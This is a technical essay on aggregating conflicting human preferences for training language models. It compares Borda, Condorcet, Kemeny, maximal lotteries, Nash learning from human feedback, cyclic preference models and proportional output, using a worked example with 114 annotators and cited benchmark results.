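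Other signals can show how strong a preference is. Ge and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger assumptions, asking each annotator once whether they strongly prefer one response reveals the full distribution, provided everyone means the same thing by "strongly". MultiPref already records whether a preference is slight or significant. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time an annotator takes to decide, based on the drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger and the person chooses once it reaches a boundary. If all annotators share the same boundary, anonymous choices and times together recover the population's average preference. Standard datasets don't yet record these times, and with long answers, differences in reading speed could easily obscure differences in preference.

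Knowing who the annotators are makes it possible to give different people different answers. Suppose half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half value them the opposite way. Any single policy has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that takes each user's group as input can reach 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives a method that achieves the bound $K$ within every group at once, even when groups overlap. The method requires each user's group memberships in both training and use. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

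If each label records who gave it, developers can also build a separate reward model for each annotator. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) represents each person's reward as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions, and cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new person's weights. Each personal model then ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule combines the rankings. Because the rankings are complete, plurality, Borda and majority comparison can again all give different results. In Freedman's tests with simulated annotators, the choice of voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

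## Whether cycles should cancel, and training methods that keep them

Complete rankings from all 114 annotators would not settle whether training should favour A, the Condorcet winner, or B, the Borda winner. The two rules disagree here only because the cyclic component of the votes affects majority comparisons but not the Borda count. Saari argues that this component should cancel, which would make B the right answer.

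### The case for cancelling

Saari's argument has three premises:

- If one annotator ranks ABC, another BCA and a third CAB, the result should be a complete tie.
- Adding a tied group to another group should not change the other group's result.
- Majority comparison lets such a group change the result, and the Borda count does not.

He concludes that Borda is right wherever the two conflict.

Each response has one first place, one second place and one last place, so a rule that treats all annotators equally and all responses equally must tie them.

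The running example contains many of these rotating trios. Removing ten of them takes out 30 annotators. The remaining 84 prefer B to A by 46 to 38 and B to C by 52 to 32, so B is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner. Adding the 30 back makes A the Condorcet winner, although the 30 are tied among themselves.

Condorcet's 1785 example against Borda supports Saari's case even better. Of 81 voters, 30 rank ABC, 29 BAC, 10 CAB, 10 BCA, 1 ACB and 1 CBA. A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, yet no positional rule elects A. Removing the ten rotating trios (ABC, BCA, CAB) and the one reverse trio (ACB, CBA, BAC) leaves 20 voters who rank ABC and 28 who rank BAC. All 48 put C last and most prefer B to A, so it is hard to see why A should win.

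Saari also offers an explanation for why majority voting goes wrong. The rotating trio gives A a 2 to 1 win over B, B a 2 to 1 win over C, and C a 2 to 1 win over A. Four other sets of three voters would produce the same tallies, and each includes at least one person whose own preferences form a cycle. In three of the sets, two voters have opposite rankings and cancel, so the remaining cyclic voter decides the result. In the fourth, all three voters are cyclic, two in one direction and one in the other. A cycle is a sensible result for all four sets. Majority voting uses only the pairwise tallies, so it treats these sets and the consistent trio alike. Saari concludes that it in effect drops the assumption that each voter is consistent.

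Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, write a profile as a table with a column for each person and a row for each pair of alternatives. Whether a person's preferences are consistent depends on the whole column, but independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the rule to work out each row separately, so it never uses a whole column. They prove that if such a rule accepts every profile, respects unanimity and has no dictator, it produces a cycle through all the alternatives for at least one profile.

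### Objections to the argument

People disagree about whether a tied group of responses should have any influence on others. Few dispute the tie itself, since majority-based rules also treat the responses in the trio equally.

Kemeny's rule, which picks the ranking that agrees with the most pairwise votes, shows why it might. For the rotating trio, ABC, BCA and CAB tie for first, each agreeing with five of the nine votes, while the other three rankings agree with only four. Two of the three winners place A above B, so the trio can be undecided about the best response and still lean towards A over B. Of the 30 annotators removed above, 20 prefer A to B, so A would win by 20 to 10 if C were not an option.

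The premise that a tied group changes nothing also nearly assumes the conclusion it supports. It is a case of reinforcement, and under the theorems of Smith and Young, reinforcement and a few milder axioms imply a scoring rule. A defender of majority rule has no reason to grant the premise in that form. Under a weaker form, if two groups share a winning ranking, the merged group should keep it. Young and Arthur Levenglick showed in 1978 that Kemeny's rule satisfies this version. The rotating trio and the 84 remaining annotators share no winning ranking, so the weaker version allows the merged result to change.

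In *Why the Count de Borda Cannot Beat the Marquis de Condorcet* (2005), the philosopher Mathias Risse argued that Saari's objections to majority rule and his case for Borda both fail. Risse thought that neither Borda's defenders nor Condorcet's have an argument the other side must accept. Saari replied in 2006, maintaining that pairwise majorities discard information about how each voter's preferences fit together.

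That reply works poorly for reward models. The Borda count can be computed from the same pairwise tallies as the majorities, so it cannot distinguish consistent voters from cyclic ones either. It produces a tie both for the rotating trio and for the four sets of voters for whom Saari thinks a cycle is the natural result. And if each annotator judges only one pair, the dataset contains no evidence of individual consistency for a voting rule to discard.

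### Mistakes and disagreements about values

If annotators share a standard and sometimes misjudge, a good rule finds the response that is best by that standard. Young studied this case in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), using Condorcet's assumption that every vote on a pair is correct with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The response most likely to be best is the Borda winner when $p$ is barely above one half, and the one whose worst result in direct comparisons is strongest when $p$ is close to 1.

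Both cases can arise with the 114 annotators. Suppose all six rankings are equally likely to be the true one before anyone votes. After the votes, a ranking's probability is proportional to $q^k$, where $q = p/(1-p)$ and $k$ is the number of the 342 choices that agree with it.

| Possible true ranking | Choices that agree |
|:---|---:|
| ABC | 188 |
| BAC | 186 |
| BCA | 184 |
| ACB | 158 |
| CAB | 156 |
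| CBA | 154 |

A is best under ABC and ACB, and B is best under BAC and BCA. ACB contributes almost nothing near the value of $p$ at which A and B are equally likely to be best, so A is more likely to be best when $q^{188} > q^{186} + q^{184}$, or $q^4 > q^2 + 1$, which requires $p$ to be above about 56%. The value of $p$ that best fits the votes is 188/342, or 55%, which gives B a 53% chance of being best and A 47%. B is more likely to be best even though the most likely ranking, ABC, puts A first, because BAC and BCA are both plausible and both put B first.

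An equal error rate on every pair is unrealistic, because responses of similar quality are harder to tell apart. If errors instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the design is balanced, total wins contain all the information about quality. The response with the most wins is then the most likely to be best, however accurate the annotators are. A rotating trio adds the same number of wins to each response, so it should change nothing. Saari's conclusion is therefore well supported when disagreement consists of mistakes of this kind.

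When annotators disagree about values, there is no true ranking to recover. Equal treatment still supports the tie, but if the tied group cancels, its 20 to 10 preference for A over B has no effect because of what the same people think of C. A committee with three fixed options might accept this, but it is harder to accept when C is in the data only because a language model happened to write it. Majority rule is awkward too, because it makes A the outright winner on a lead of two votes. Saari's argument doesn't settle the choice for these annotators.

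### Majority labels

The simplest way to side with the majority is to train on majority labels. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns Bradley-Terry training into the Copeland rule. In Saari's geometry, Copeland is close to Borda because both find the nearest point on the transitivity plane, but Copeland first rounds every margin to a full win or a full loss.

Rounding makes it look as if all 114 annotators ranked A over B over C. It treats A's 58 to 56 win over B as being as decisive as B's 72 to 42 win over C. With free scores, the size of the gaps between them would then depend on the penalty or the stopping time rather than on how divided the annotators were.

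The label for a close pair is also unreliable. If a population splits 58 to 56 in favour of A and a developer asks three random people from it, the majority will pick A only 51% of the time. Getting the label right 95% of the time would take about 8,800 people. Ge and colleagues proved that, with linear rewards, rules that use only majority preferences can also reverse a unanimous preference.

### Maximal lotteries

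Majority labels still produce a tie when the majorities form a cycle. A maximal lottery handles cycles by choosing a probability for each response instead of a score. Imagine a game in which two players each name a response, and the first player's payoff is the majority margin of their response over the other player's. A maximal lottery is a way of choosing at random that never loses on average. If $p_i$ is the probability of response $i$ and $m_{ij}$ is its margin over $j$, the condition is

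$$\sum_i p_i\,m_{ij} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every response } j.$$

In the pure cycle, where each majority is two thirds, every margin is 1/3 in one direction or the other. The conditions against A, B and C are

$$\tfrac13(p_C - p_B) \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac13(p_A - p_C) \ge 0, \qquad \tfrac13(p_B - p_A) \ge 0.$$

Together they require $p_C \ge p_B \ge p_A \ge p_C$, so each response gets a probability of one third.

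In the running example, the lottery always gives A. A beats both B and C by a margin of 2/114, and any lottery that sometimes gives B or C loses to A on average, so this solution is unique. B's margin of 30 over C doesn't affect the result.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for training language models. They point out that under ordinary training, chance would give one member of a cycle a slightly higher reward, and strong optimisation would then favour it for no good reason. They also cite a proof that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions for random choice. Maximal lotteries, which appeared earlier under the name Nash learning, also have a better worst-case guarantee for average utility.

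### Nash learning

Google DeepMind's Nash learning from human feedback applies the same game to whole language models. Developers train a preference model that reads two responses together and predicts how often people would prefer one to the other. They then train the language model to produce responses that beat those of any rival model, usually by having it play against earlier versions of itself. For a single prompt with finitely many responses and no penalty for drifting from the starting model, the solution is a maximal lottery.

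Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, this solution mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, and that it then mixes at least three. In their random-ranking model with three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of responses $n$ grows. They see mixing as a way to preserve minority preferences, but a minority gets nothing whenever a Condorcet winner exists, so the 56 annotators who prefer B to A would never see B.

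In practice, the self-play may stop before it reaches the solution. One common version multiplies each response's probability in every round by $e^{\eta P}$, where $P$ is its average win share against the current model and $\eta$ is the step size. In the running example, A's average win share exceeds B's by $(1 - 15\,d_C)/114$, where $d_C$ is how often the model gives C. If all three responses start out equally common, A falls behind B by $4\eta/114$ on a log scale in the first round and regains less than $\eta/114$ in each later round. A therefore cannot overtake B before the sixth round, however large the steps. Huang and colleagues ran three rounds, after which B, the Borda winner, would still be ahead of A in this example.

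In the pure cycle, the updates circle the solution. A small imbalance between the three responses grows by about 0.5% a round when $\eta = 1$. Huang and colleagues prove that a version of the method converges, but their guarantee applies to the average of the models from all rounds, not to the last model.

### Where the lotteries misbehave

Small changes in the votes can have large effects. If two of the annotators who rank ABC switched to BAC, B would beat A by 58 to 56, and the lottery would jump from always giving A to always giving B. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that both ordinary RLHF without a drift penalty and Nash learning make such jumps at near-ties.

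Extra support can also lower a response's probability. In any three-way cycle, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose two annotators switch from BAC to BCA, as in the earlier example of a near-cycle. A then beats B by 2 votes, B beats C by 30 and C beats A by 2, so the probabilities are 30/34 for A and 2/34 each for B and C. If four other annotators then move A above B, A's margin over B rises to 10. A's probability falls from 88% to 71%, while the probability of C, which beats A, rises from 6% to 24%.

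Near-copies of a response can do harm, although exact copies do not. Add A*, a light rewrite of A, to the running example. Suppose 60 annotators prefer A* to A and 54 prefer A. All but two annotators rank the two versions next to each other. The other two rank B below A and above A*. A* then beats A by 6 votes, A beats B by 2, and B beats A* by 2. The lottery gives B 60%, and A and A* get 20% each. A had 100% before A* was added, and the two versions together now have 40%.

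### Models that represent cycles

Nash learning needs a preference model that can express a cycle. A network that reads both responses together can do so, but it has to run once for every pair. The General Preference Model (GPM) processes each response once and turns it into a vector. In its smallest version, the vector is a point with length $L_i$ and angle $\phi_i$, and the predicted log-odds that people prefer $i$ to $j$ are

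$$s(i,j) = L_i L_j \sin(\phi_j - \phi_i).$$

Each response beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three responses at 0, 120 and 240 degrees form a cycle, and giving their vectors a length of 0.89 reproduces the two-thirds majorities. Larger versions combine several such circles.

A single circle cannot represent a cycle of three responses together with a fourth that beats them all, because the three would have to fit inside the half-circle ahead of the fourth. Huang and colleagues prove that two circles can represent this pattern. They also argue that no fixed number of circles is enough for every cycle, but their proof fixes the vectors of the cycle's members in advance, and two circles can represent the same cycle with different vectors.

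Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) gives each response an ordinary reward as well as a vector:

$$s(i,j) = r_i - r_j + v_i^{\top} W v_j.$$

The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the two responses changes the sign of the result. Both parts take their input from the same language model, and another component sets the strength of the cyclic part based on the prompt. The model limits the size of the rewards and gives every vector a length of 1. A response that beats every other response needs only a high reward.

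This form can reproduce all three win shares of the 114 annotators. The rewards are 0.023 for A, 0.168 for B and −0.191 for C, and the cyclic part adds 0.180 to the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. B has the highest reward, yet the model correctly predicts that A beats B. The developer still has to decide whether the language model should produce B, which maximises the reward, or A, which is the solution of the Nash game.

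Huang and colleagues trained all three kinds of model on the same preference data and tested them on *RewardBench 2*. The table gives each model's average score over six areas. For GPM and HRC, it gives the score of the better of two sizes.

| Starting model | Bradley-Terry | GPM | HRC |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2B | 55.93 | 56.40 | 57.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 70.95 |

They also used the preference models to train language models. With Gemma as the preference model, their full method won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts where a language model judges the responses. Self-play with a Bradley-Terry model won 40.9%, and self-play with GPM won 42.1%.

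### Do the gains show that people's preferences are cyclic?

These gains are not evidence of cycles in human preferences, because *RewardBench 2* tests whether a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, which it can do without cycles. Huang and colleagues emphasise HRC's result on questions with several equally good answers, where the Llama version scored 74.51% and Bradley-Terry 73.53%. The percentages match a set of 102 questions, so the difference is one question. Ordinary rewards can in any case represent equally good answers as ties.

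The part of HRC meant to capture cycles probably captures some ordinary quality too. It is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero. In the Gemma version, their average was about (0.13, −0.51), more than half as long as a single vector. Some of the improvement could therefore come from scoring quality more flexibly.

The language model also did best when training gave the cyclic part less weight. In round $t$, the full method multiplies the ordinary part by $1 + 1/\sqrt{t}$ and the cyclic part by $1 - 1/\sqrt{t}$, so over three rounds the cyclic part has weights of 0, 0.29 and 0.42. With Llama as the preference model, the language model trained on this schedule won 41.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, another test with a language-model judge. It won 40.6% when both parts had full weight throughout, and 38.7% when the schedule was reversed to emphasise the cyclic part.

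HRC did learn cycles in one experiment, but Huang and colleagues had built them into the data. They took three responses, each best on a different quality, and varied which quality decided each pair. They then added a fourth response that beat the other three. The models first learned the three pairs involving the fourth response, which raised their accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then all but the smallest GPM learned the cycle. The design therefore works when cycles are present, but on the real votes from Chatbot Arena described earlier, a method that can represent cycles predicted slightly worse than single ratings.

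### Dividing the output in proportion to support

Kim and colleagues think that disagreement should show in the output even when there is a Condorcet winner. They want a response that 30% of people rank first to appear about 30% of the time. Pairwise data do not reveal first choices, but they do limit them, because everyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to its toughest rival. A response's lowest win share, $u_i$, is therefore the most first-choice support it could have. Their method sets

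$$\pi(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

For the 114 annotators, the lowest win counts are 58 for A, 56 for B and 42 for C. The model gives A 37% of the time, B 36% and C 27%, while their first-choice shares are 29%, 34% and 37%. Kim and colleagues guarantee every response at least $1/\sum_j u_j$ of its first-choice share, where $u_j$ is response $j$'s lowest win count divided by the number of annotators. Here that minimum is 73%, which is exactly the fraction of its first-choice share that C gets.

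These probabilities change much less at near-ties than those of the other methods. The table compares the methods in the running example, in the near-cycle that results when two annotators switch from BAC to BCA, and in the pure cycle. The results for the two methods that learn rewards are for very strong optimisation.

| Method | Running example | Near-cycle | Pure cycle |
|:---|:---|:---|:---|
| Bradley-Terry on all votes | B always | B always | Same as starting model |
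| Bradley-Terry on majority labels | A always | Same as starting model | Same as starting model |
| Maximal lottery | A always | A 88%, B 6%, C 6% | One third each |
| Kim and colleagues | A 37%, B 36%, C 27% | A 36%, B 36%, C 27% | One third each |

No rule can guarantee every response a share of its first-choice support and also always give the Condorcet winner, because always giving the winner would leave nothing for the other responses. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that moves the method gradually towards the response with the highest $u_i$. At the extreme, the method always gives that response, which is a Condorcet winner if one exists. Young's analysis also favours this rule when annotators are very accurate.

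In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, ordinary RLHF and Nash learning chose films that people preferred to a random one 78% and 77% of the time, but gave no probability to some films that people ranked first. The proportional method's choices were preferred only 60% of the time, but it gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first. The benefit was less consistent in tests on a language model with two simulated groups of users. When the groups differed in expertise, the proportional method's lowest ratio of output to support was 0.14, against 0.13 for DPO. When they differed in preferred style, it was 0.50 against 0.38.

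The method can also reward responses that nobody likes best. In the population described earlier with the same pairwise votes but no first choices for C, C still appears 27% of the time. Duplicates are also a problem, since adding an exact copy of A to the running example, with annotators choosing between the two at random, raises their combined share to 54%, from 37% for A alone.

Proportional output suits questions of taste better than questions of fact. If 30% of annotators prefer a wrong answer to the right one, the trained model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time.
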